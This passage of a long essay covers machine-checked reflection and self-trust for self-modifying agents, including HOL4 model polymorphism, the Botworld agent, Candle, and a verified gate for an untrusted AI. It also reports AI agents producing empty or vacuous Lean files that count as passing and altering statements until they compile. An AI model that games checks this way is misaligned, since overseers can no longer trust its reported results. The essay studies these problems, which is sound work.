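φ need not be true. Take the predicate v ≠ t + 1 from the paper. "For every t, 0 ≠ t + 1" is true, and "for every t, 1 ≠ t + 1" is false, since it fails when t is 0. The program can produce a reflection theorem for either sentence. For the false one, the theorem amounts to saying that inner HOL has no proof of it.

There is also a *uniform* version. For a predicate like this one, it gives a single theorem that covers every value of v.

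### Why this does not contradict Löb's theorem

Let A be the large-cardinal assumption. HOL4 proves A → (□φ → φ), but Löb's theorem would apply only if □φ → φ were proved without A. Adding A as an axiom makes □φ → φ provable, but in the stronger theory HOL + A, while the box still refers to proofs in HOL alone. The first step of the finite series is similar, since T₁ proves that T₀ is sound. HOL + A proves that HOL is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency.

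Choosing A → ψ as φ does not get around this, even though a HOL proof of A → ψ amounts to a proof of ψ in HOL + A. A is about µ, and µ does not fit inside itself, so the program would produce a theorem with the impossible hypothesis that µ is smaller than µ. If the inner proof instead makes its assumption about another type ν, the outer theorem needs both ν and µ to be strongly inaccessible, with ν smaller than µ. The outer logic always has to assume one more large cardinal than the inner proof does.

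### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the need for repeated reflection with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. One simple safeguard is to require a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and to check that the replacement code is unchanged. The designers then have to verify that code only once. But if an update may also change how later updates work, the system needs a proof that the new version is safe together with everything it might install. That version may rely on proofs about its own successors, so one use of the reflection principle is not enough.

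*Model polymorphism* allows repeated reflection by counting large cardinals. LCA(0) means that `ind` fits inside µ. LCA(t + 1) means that µ is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset for which LCA(t) holds. LCA(7) therefore provides seven increasing strongly inaccessible sizes.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The HOL4 result then reads:

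*If inner HOL proves that LCA(t) → Safe(t, v) for all t, then LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for all t.*

Suppose a first version, v₀, installs an update v only if it comes with an inner HOL proof that LCA(t) → Safe(t, v) for all t.

1. The designers prove Safe(0, v₀), which covers everything v₀ does apart from updates.
2. v₀ is then safe for t + 1 updates if every v it may install is safe for t updates.
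3. For any such v there is a proof of the required form, so LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).
4. By lines 2 and 3, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀).
5. By lines 1 and 4, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀) for all t.

Line 5 is the condition v₀ requires its own updates to meet. The same argument works in inner HOL for an update with the same rule, so v₀ can approve a successor of its own kind, which can then do the same. Each use of reflection uses up one large cardinal, but each update also leaves one fewer update to cover.

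Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here either. Applying the principle to a proof of LCA(t) → Safe(t, v) gives only LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v), which is weaker because it assumes one more cardinal.

The number t plays the role that κ plays in the theory T_κ of parametric polymorphism. T_κ includes an axiom that lets it rely on its own proofs, whereas the HOL4 version derives reflection from an assumption about the sizes of sets. The HOL4 version is called model polymorphism because its proof may use a slightly different model of inner HOL for each t.

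Someone who accepts seven nested inaccessible cardinals can conclude only that v₀ is safe for seven updates. Concluding that it is safe forever requires accepting LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal κ, which is strongly inaccessible and has κ strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. A much weaker assumption is enough, such as one strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists study much stronger assumptions, but it is still odd for the safety of a file to depend on one of this kind.

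### What HOL4 checked

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Everything inner HOL proves is true in every model | HOL4 theorem from earlier work, with set-theoretic axioms for µ as a hypothesis |
| A strongly inaccessible µ supplies that set theory | HOL4 theorem |
| An inner expression means the same as its outer counterpart | a program proves a theorem for each expression |
| If inner HOL proves φ, then φ | a program proves a theorem for each φ |
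| Model polymorphism | a program proves a theorem for each predicate Safe |
| µ is strongly inaccessible; LCA(t) holds for every t | assumption |
| A Mahlo cardinal gives a model in which LCA(t) holds for every t | argument on paper |
| An actual self-replacing operating system is safe | example only |

The program is necessary because no single sentence of HOL can state the reflection principle for every φ. Such a sentence would have to define truth for all of HOL's own sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The program is about 1,800 lines of ML, HOL4's implementation language, and relies on about 1,000 lines of proof script.

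An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) remarked that this implementation could not easily be verified. Without such verification, the program may fail on a new input, but any theorem it produces is still true because HOL4's kernel checks it. If the program changed the meaning of φ when translating it into inner HOL, the certificate theorem would be false and the program could not prove it, which would reveal the mistake.

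The results are conditional, as is the Rocq version of Löb's theorem. Further work could prove the hypotheses of the Rocq theorem, but it could only weaken the assumption about µ.

The same reviewer considered this the first system in a general-purpose mechanized logic to support a tower of such reasoning, its height limited only by the available cardinals. The reviewer also pointed out that the paper lacked a worked example of a self-updating program, and that there seemed to be no program inside HOL that could check an inner HOL proof. A suggester–verifier agent needs such a checker.

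Two reviewers on Open Philanthropy's staff doubted the problem would matter for real AI systems, which they expected to rely more on heuristics or probabilities than on proofs. One of them still called the paper a meaningful step forward, given the problem it set out to solve.

### Botworld and the unfinished agent

The next step was to build an agent that uses model polymorphism. MIRI's *New paper* explains the motive. Researchers had little hands-on experience with formal systems that model themselves, and Fallenstein thought that working only on the theory could leave them with a poor sense of where the engineering problems lie. The HOL4 work had already revealed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from HOL's *polymorphism*, its use of type variables that can stand for any type.

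The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI safety, gave Kumar $36,750 for the project. Its *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes the plan to implement toy agents that reason about their own modifications, to learn what makes this hard, and to encourage the builders of proof assistants to support such reasoning.

The agents were to operate in Botworld, a environment designed by Soares and Fallenstein. MIRI (2014) had released it as a Haskell program with a built-in explanation. Botworld is a grid of squares containing robots and items, and it changes in discrete steps according to fixed rules. Each robot has a processor whose speed determines how many instructions the robot can run between steps. Robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. An agent's code is therefore part of the world, and other robots can read or change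 it. In *Exploring Botworld*, Soares wrote that he and Fallenstein meant Botworld for studying how a given agent handles a given situation, not for programming contests.

The plan was for a Botworld robot to turn itself into a provably safe robot with the same suggester–verifier design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in slides also titled *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, reported how far they had got:

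| Part | State in 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation | available |
| Translation from HOL into CakeML programs, with proofs | available |
| Translation from HOL4's logic into the logic of Candle, with proofs | available |
| Candle, a theorem prover verified to be sound | in progress |
| Formal definition of Botworld in HOL | done |
| Suggester–verifier program | designed |
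| Proof that the suggester–verifier program is correct | partial |
| Model-polymorphism library | in progress |
| Robot that replaces itself with a provably safe successor | not built |

The HOL4 version of Botworld is a function that takes the state of the world and returns the next state, and its robots run CakeML programs. The implementation also defines a state with a hole where the agent's action goes, so that actions can be compared. Filling the hole with different actions gives different histories of the world, and the suggester has to prove that its action leads to a history at least as good as the default's.

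According to a second set of slides by Kumar and Fallenstein, the program first runs the default policy to get a default action and next program. It passes these to the suggester, which returns its own action and next program, along with a theorem. The verifier only has to check that the theorem has the right form. In a prover like Candle, only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem", so the existence of the object shows that the proof was valid.

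One of the two difficulties that slowed the project was running the suggester. The agent should be able to run any suggester program it is given, but a verified way to run new code while a program is running was still a research topic. Kumar and Fallenstein instead pasted the suggester's code into the agent's.

The other difficulty was the size of the suggester's proof, which has to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, all inside the copy of the logic that Candle uses. The 2015 reflection program's running time grows faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein began a second version that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms, which saves work but leaves more statements for a person to check.

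By their own account, the project changed from building the agent to finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from being able to build it. Kumar estimated that the agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it needed. That was far more work than the grant could pay for, but the project did answer Fallenstein's question about where the engineering problems were.

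The code is on GitHub as Botworld.HOL, and the slides also mention a draft report. As of December 2026, no account of the project later than the 2017 slides had been found, so work seems to have stopped in 2017 or soon after. Dating it would require the repository's history.

### Candle

Kumar and other researchers later finished Candle and published their first paper on it in 2022. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes it as a verified clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. HOL4 has checked a theorem that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the whole system, down to the machine code.

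Candle supplies the proof checker that the external reviewer found missing in 2016. It probably also removes much of the difficulty with running new code, because it accepts commands while running and compiles them with a built-in verified compiler.

Candle does not remove the Löbian obstacle. HOL4 uses the same logic as Candle, so proving in HOL4 that Candle never exports a contradiction requires assuming a large enough universe of sets. An agent that reasons in Candle's logic can know that a successor's checker accepts only valid proofs, but it still needs something like model polymorphism to infer that what the successor proves is true.

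As of December 2026, no one appears to have tried to resume work on the Botworld agent. The estimate of four person-years is out of date because AI agents can now write tens of thousands of lines of checked proof in a few days, as the Lean proof of the bounded Löb theorem shows.

### A 2026 repository that builds on this work

The closest thing to a successor is *svenvs*, a 2026 HOL4 project by a single GitHub user, emberian. It concerns an untrusted AI program, the "inhabitant", that can act only through a verified gate. The gate allows an action or self-modification only if it comes with a suitable proof, so this is the suggester–verifier design again, with Candle as the verifier. The README also describes changes to Candle's own kernel.

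emberian divides the checking into three tiers. The first needs only HOL4, and an automatic process re-proves it whenever the code changes. That process also confirms that the proofs never use `cheat`, HOL4's counterpart to Lean's `sorry`. The second tier needs the full CakeML and Candle development, and the third a running copy of Candle. The automatic process does not cover these two tiers.

According to the README, the first tier includes a proof that the gate stays safe through repeated self-modification. Results about changing the real Candle kernel belong to the second tier, and nobody has yet replaced the kernel of a running system this way. emberian warns that the proofs do not verify alignment or show that the inhabitant is safe, since they cover only the gate and rest on named assumptions.

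One of those assumptions, `loeb_reflection`, is still open. It is the step in which a sound kernel certifies a successor with a logically *stronger* kernel. The assumption is not needed when the new kernel is merely faster or has a new rule that the old rules already justify. The old kernel then doesn't have to prove its own logic sound, because one can show that the new kernel proves nothing the old one could not. Milawa, an earlier theorem prover that could replace its own proof checker, required this kind of proof.

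emberian expects to derive `loeb_reflection` from the LCA hierarchy, using the library *hol-reflection*, which contains the 2015 work. The README attributes the delay to a lack of processing power and memory, and not to a gap in the logic. This is plausible, because Kumar and Fallenstein had already found that the library slows down sharply as definitions accumulate. Until someone completes the derivation, however, the claim that only computing power is missing has not been tested.

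The assumption is in a single definition, so a search for `cheat` does not find it. Any theorem that relies on the assumption is conditional on it. If the derivation succeeds, the large-cardinal assumption will replace this one.

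## Would machine-checking change how much to believe these results?

The theorem that two DupocBots cooperate could mislead a reader in three ways. Its proof may contain a mistake. The proof may be correct but establish something other than what the reader thinks it does. Or the theorem may be true as the reader understands it, but about programs that have too little in common with real AI systems to be informative about them. Each way of checking a theorem helps with some of these doubts and not with others:

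| | Is the proof right? | Does the statement match the claim? | Does the model fit real agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper proof | readers catch some mistakes | the wording is familiar but can be vague | no help |
| GL solver | exposes wrong answers for single matches | someone has to encode the agents correctly | no help |
| Proof assistant | leaves almost no doubt | every definition is explicit, but someone has to translate the claim | no help |

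Formalizing a theorem requires writing down every assumption, which makes the model easier to criticize. But machine-checking the proof doesn't test whether real agents resemble the model.

### A calculation with invented probabilities

A machine check is worth more when a mistake was more likely beforehand. For example, one claim might have a textbook-style proof of a few lines, like the theorem that FairBot cooperates with itself. Another might depend on many pages of counting symbols, like bounded inner necessitation, which limits how long it takes to verify a proof. After reading both proofs on paper, someone might give the first claim a 99% chance of being true and the second 80% (these numbers are invented).

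A team then publishes a Lean proof of each claim, with no gaps and no added axioms. If a claim is true, assume a 90% chance that the team would publish such a proof. If it is false, the team can't have proved it, so the Lean theorem must differ from the claim. Assume a 50% chance that the team would publish the proof without noticing the difference if nobody compares the Lean statement with the claim, and a 5% chance if an expert does.

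Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of each claim by the ratio of these chances, which is 90/50 = 1.8 without the comparison and 90/5 = 18 with it. For the long claim, 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With the comparison, they become 72 to 1, or 98.6%.

| Evidence | Short claim | Long claim |
|---|---|---|
| Paper proof only | 99% | 80% |
| Lean proof, nobody compares the statement | 99.4% | 87.8% |
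| Lean proof, an expert compares the statement | 99.9% | 98.6% |

The same evidence raises the probability of the long claim by almost 19 percentage points and that of the short claim by less than 1. More than half of the long claim's gain depends on the expert's comparison.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model resembles real AI agents closely enough for a theorem about it to be informative. With an expert's comparison, the chance that the long claim is both true and informative rises from 8.0% to 9.9%, and the chance for the short claim rises from 9.9% to 10.0%. Evidence that raised the 10% to 20% would double all four numbers. Someone who wants to predict real agents would gain far more from such evidence than from a Lean proof.

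### How likely the proofs are to be wrong

The results about agents with limited search are closest to the long claim. Duclaux and colleagues call the self-referential arguments behind them "laborious and error-prone by hand", and there is some evidence for this. Critch and colleagues published a false outcome for DIMCID, and their condition on how fast a search limit must grow is too weak for a system like S. They also assumed a much tighter limit on how much work verifying a proof takes than Duclaux and colleagues could prove for S. The theorem about two DupocBots still holds with the looser limit, but an argument with a smaller margin would have failed.

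The DIMCID example appeared in 2022 and its short refutation only in 2026, which suggests that few people had checked it.

Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, gives a rough idea of what formalization turns up in other published work. Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech had a language-model agent translate research papers on economics and computation into Lean. By June 2026 it had finished eleven papers and parts of three more. Garg reports no fatal mistakes, but several small ones. One theorem concerns a rating system that combines a product's t ratings with a prior estimate. It states that the variance of the estimated quality strictly falls as the prior gets more weight, η. The variance is

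t·q(1 − q) / (η(α + β) + t)²,

where q is the true quality and α and β describe the prior. If q is 0 or 1, the variance is 0 whatever η is, so it can't fall. The theorem needs the extra assumption that q lies strictly between 0 and 1. In another paper a printed bound appears to lack a factor of 2, but the corrected bound still supports the conclusion the authors drew from it.

Going by these papers, formalization will more often repair a published theorem than overturn it. But the sample is small and far from random. Seven of the eleven papers are Garg's own, and he set at least one other paper aside until a stronger model could fill in what it left out, so the count may exclude the papers with the worst gaps.

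The 2014 theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot are closer to the short claim. Several people have proved FairBot-style cooperation, the GL solver gives the same result, and Löb's theorem has a kernel-checked proof for PA. A Lean proof that FairBot cooperates with itself would hardly change anyone's confidence.

A Lean proof of the claim about WaitFairBot would add more confidence, because Barasz and colleagues only sketched the argument for it. A Lean proof for the endless series of theories that tiling agents can use would too. The procrastination paradox shows how easily an argument that relies on a successor's reasoning can go wrong.

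### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

When an AI agent writes the Lean code, the main risk is an error in the statement rather than in the proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the first run of an automatic pipeline produced five empty files, which counted as successes because they compiled. A stricter test still accepted `def CongruentNumber := True`, a placeholder with no mathematical content. After another correction, the pipeline produced a proper definition but left out the theorem.

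Ordinary mistakes are subtler, because a mistranslated statement can still compile. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the 227 also passed a comparison with the textbook by two language models. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed this comparison, and by majority vote judged 54 to be mistakes and 13 to be faithful. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling. Nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the comparison, so an agent that keeps revising a statement until it compiles can change its meaning.

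Newer models do much better on these short statements. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review classified only 4 as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did this review, so it was partly judging its own work.

Whole papers are harder, because the meaning of a statement may depend on assumptions made many pages earlier. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean projects, all of which compiled without `sorry`. Four experts, two per paper, compared the 494 formal items with the papers. They judged 21 items, from seven papers, to be unfaithful.

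One of these was a remark that the path of a certain system converges in a strong sense if a particular property holds. The Lean theorem assumed the property and concluded the same property. Without the mathematical details, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem remark (P : Prop) : P → P := id
```

The path does not appear in it. The system's semantic check passed the statement, the kernel accepted the proof, and an axiom listing would not have revealed the problem.

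An error rate of 21 in 494 is about 4%. If a theorem rested on ten definitions, each with an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about a third. Real errors cluster (thirteen papers had none), so the risk for a typical project is probably lower. Also, people designed the ten definitions behind the DupocBot theorem.

That division of labor looks wise given an expert review described in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026). Ilin and Nugent had Claude Code prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the formal statement themselves, using only definitions from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. It produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine working days.

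One of the two authors, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code. The reviewer considered one of the agent's 62 new definitions well made. Some gave misleading names to things mathlib already had, and others fitted only one step of the proof. AI agents spent about two more weeks responding to the review. They renamed files and generalized theorems when asked, but a second review found no noticeable improvement in the definitions.

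These poor definitions make the code hard to reuse, but they cast no doubt on the theorem, because none of them appears in its statement. Theorems about proof-based agents, however, do have new definitions in their statements. Mathlib has no definition of DupocBot, for example, so someone has to write one, and the theorem's meaning depends on it. AI agents may give such definitions too little attention. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that AI agents, unlike people, treat every open `sorry` as a request for help and a main target for their changes.

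Checking that a Lean statement matches a paper's claim requires someone who can read Lean, and few people can. For each paper in Garg's library, a short file collects the definitions and theorem statements that a reader should compare with the original. A language model without access to the paper translates them from Lean back into ordinary notation, and a second model checks whether the translation matches the paper. This process approved 290 of 293 statements across all 14 papers. Human reviewers had checked only ten, all from one paper. They approved eight and were unsure about two, which depended on the library's own definitions of convexity and of a global minimum.

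Garg warns that the judge may repeat the translator's mistakes because the same kind of agent does both jobs. He says even he finds it hard to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for making choices under uncertainty, is correct.

Even when the Lean statement matches the written one, the Lean proof may not follow the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for a Lean version of this argument and got a correct proof that used the right factorization.

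Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim that the written lemma is false, but the Lean code supports only the weaker version, so anyone using the stronger one has to rely on the written proof.

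Critch's bounded Löb theorem is in a similar position, because the narrower Lean theorem does not confirm his general argument.

### What to check in a large machine-written proof

Software can do most of the checking needed to trust the DupocBot theorem, so nobody needs to read all 159,000 lines of Lean. A reader's time is better spent checking the statement, the definitions it uses, and any hypothesis that might already contain the conclusion.

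*A trace costs one quantifier* (2026), a paper on nonlocal games, shows how to make a machine-checked result easy to verify. Its main proof passes two independent kernel checkers. A short, separate file restates the theorem using only mathlib and a few definitions that a reader can inspect. A single command runs comparator, which confirms that the long proof establishes this statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) also includes a table that pairs each numbered result with its Lean theorem, and notes that a referee can run comparator without reading the proof files.

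*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a paper at ICML 2026, automates the axiom listing. Every build checks which axioms each of the project's 56 declarations uses, and fails if the list has changed. The project's main theorem is about games in which players do best by cooperating if the others do too. It shows that a commitment mechanism makes cooperation a safe choice for each player, provided an outside source reports the players' intentions truthfully.

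The code gives this proviso a named definition, with one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. The examples show that the condition is neither impossible to meet nor automatically true, but not that any real device meets it. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, apparently a companion paper, proposes the mechanism as a component for AI systems with formal safety guarantees, but only sketches the hardware that would have to make the reports.

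Easy theorems can test definitions in the same way. If a mistake in the definition of □_k made every search succeed, DupocBot would cooperate with DefectBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects. If a mistake made every search fail, DupocBot would defect against CooperateBot, but they prove that it cooperates for large k. Their 78 outcome theorems so also test the ten trusted definitions. These tests catch large errors but would probably miss a slightly wrong symbol count, which could matter for the nine undecided pairs.

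### Is rigor what agent foundations lacks?

Most criticism of the MIRI results, including that of Open Philanthropy's staff reviewers, is about relevance. A better-checked proof would not answer it.

The results belong to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand real agents, but he works almost entirely by proving theorems and finds it hard to see how an experiment could help. He argues that powerful agents don't exist yet and that current AI models don't show the behavior he wants to explain. He thinks the field needs to better understand the information it already has rather than collect more data. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments. But according to Altair,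 researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects to study, so even a flawless proof may be about the wrong ones.

A reader who does not work in AI safety replied to the post that experiments are needed to show that a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. The critic argues that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, a point the critic credits to Conor Leahy. If a theory of agency explains nothing about humans or current AI models, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous models. The critic adds that mathematics gives an impression of certainty that isn't justified until the model is known to be useful.

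Another commenter objected that thought experiments and mathematics have given science many of its basic concepts, including relativity and the Turing machine, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that those theories succeeded because scientists later tested them.

The critic gives the example of a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, which is of little use if the constants are too large for anyone to run the algorithm. The DupocBot theorem has much the same problem, because it leaves the required limit k unknown. More formal work could help with this particular complaint. A checked proof with a small, explicit k, together with a sensible search, would connect the theorem to programs that people can run.

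MIRI did not pursue this research mainly to verify AI systems, and its researchers did not expect advanced AI to need a complete proof of safety. They compared AI developers to people trying to build a rocket before anyone had invented calculus or orbital mechanics. Having that theory would help the rocket builders check their designs, but it would mainly help them understand what they were doing.

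By that standard, the DupocBot theorem has some value even if no real system ever searches for proofs, because it contradicts nearly everyone's intuition. For the same reason, a machine-checked proof of it is especially welcome.

Duclaux and colleagues make the testable prediction that programs generally cooperate more when they have more information about their opponents. This came from extending their model to programs with only partial information. In one set of calculations, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs' information removed 47% of their uncertainty about which opponent they faced. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

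The jump is probably so sharp because the model has only eight programs, all equally cautious. Duclaux and colleagues still expect the general effect in frontier language models, though they acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and neural networks. Researchers could test this by varying how much language-model agents can learn about one another before they choose. If cooperation did not increase as the agents learned more, that would count against the toy model.
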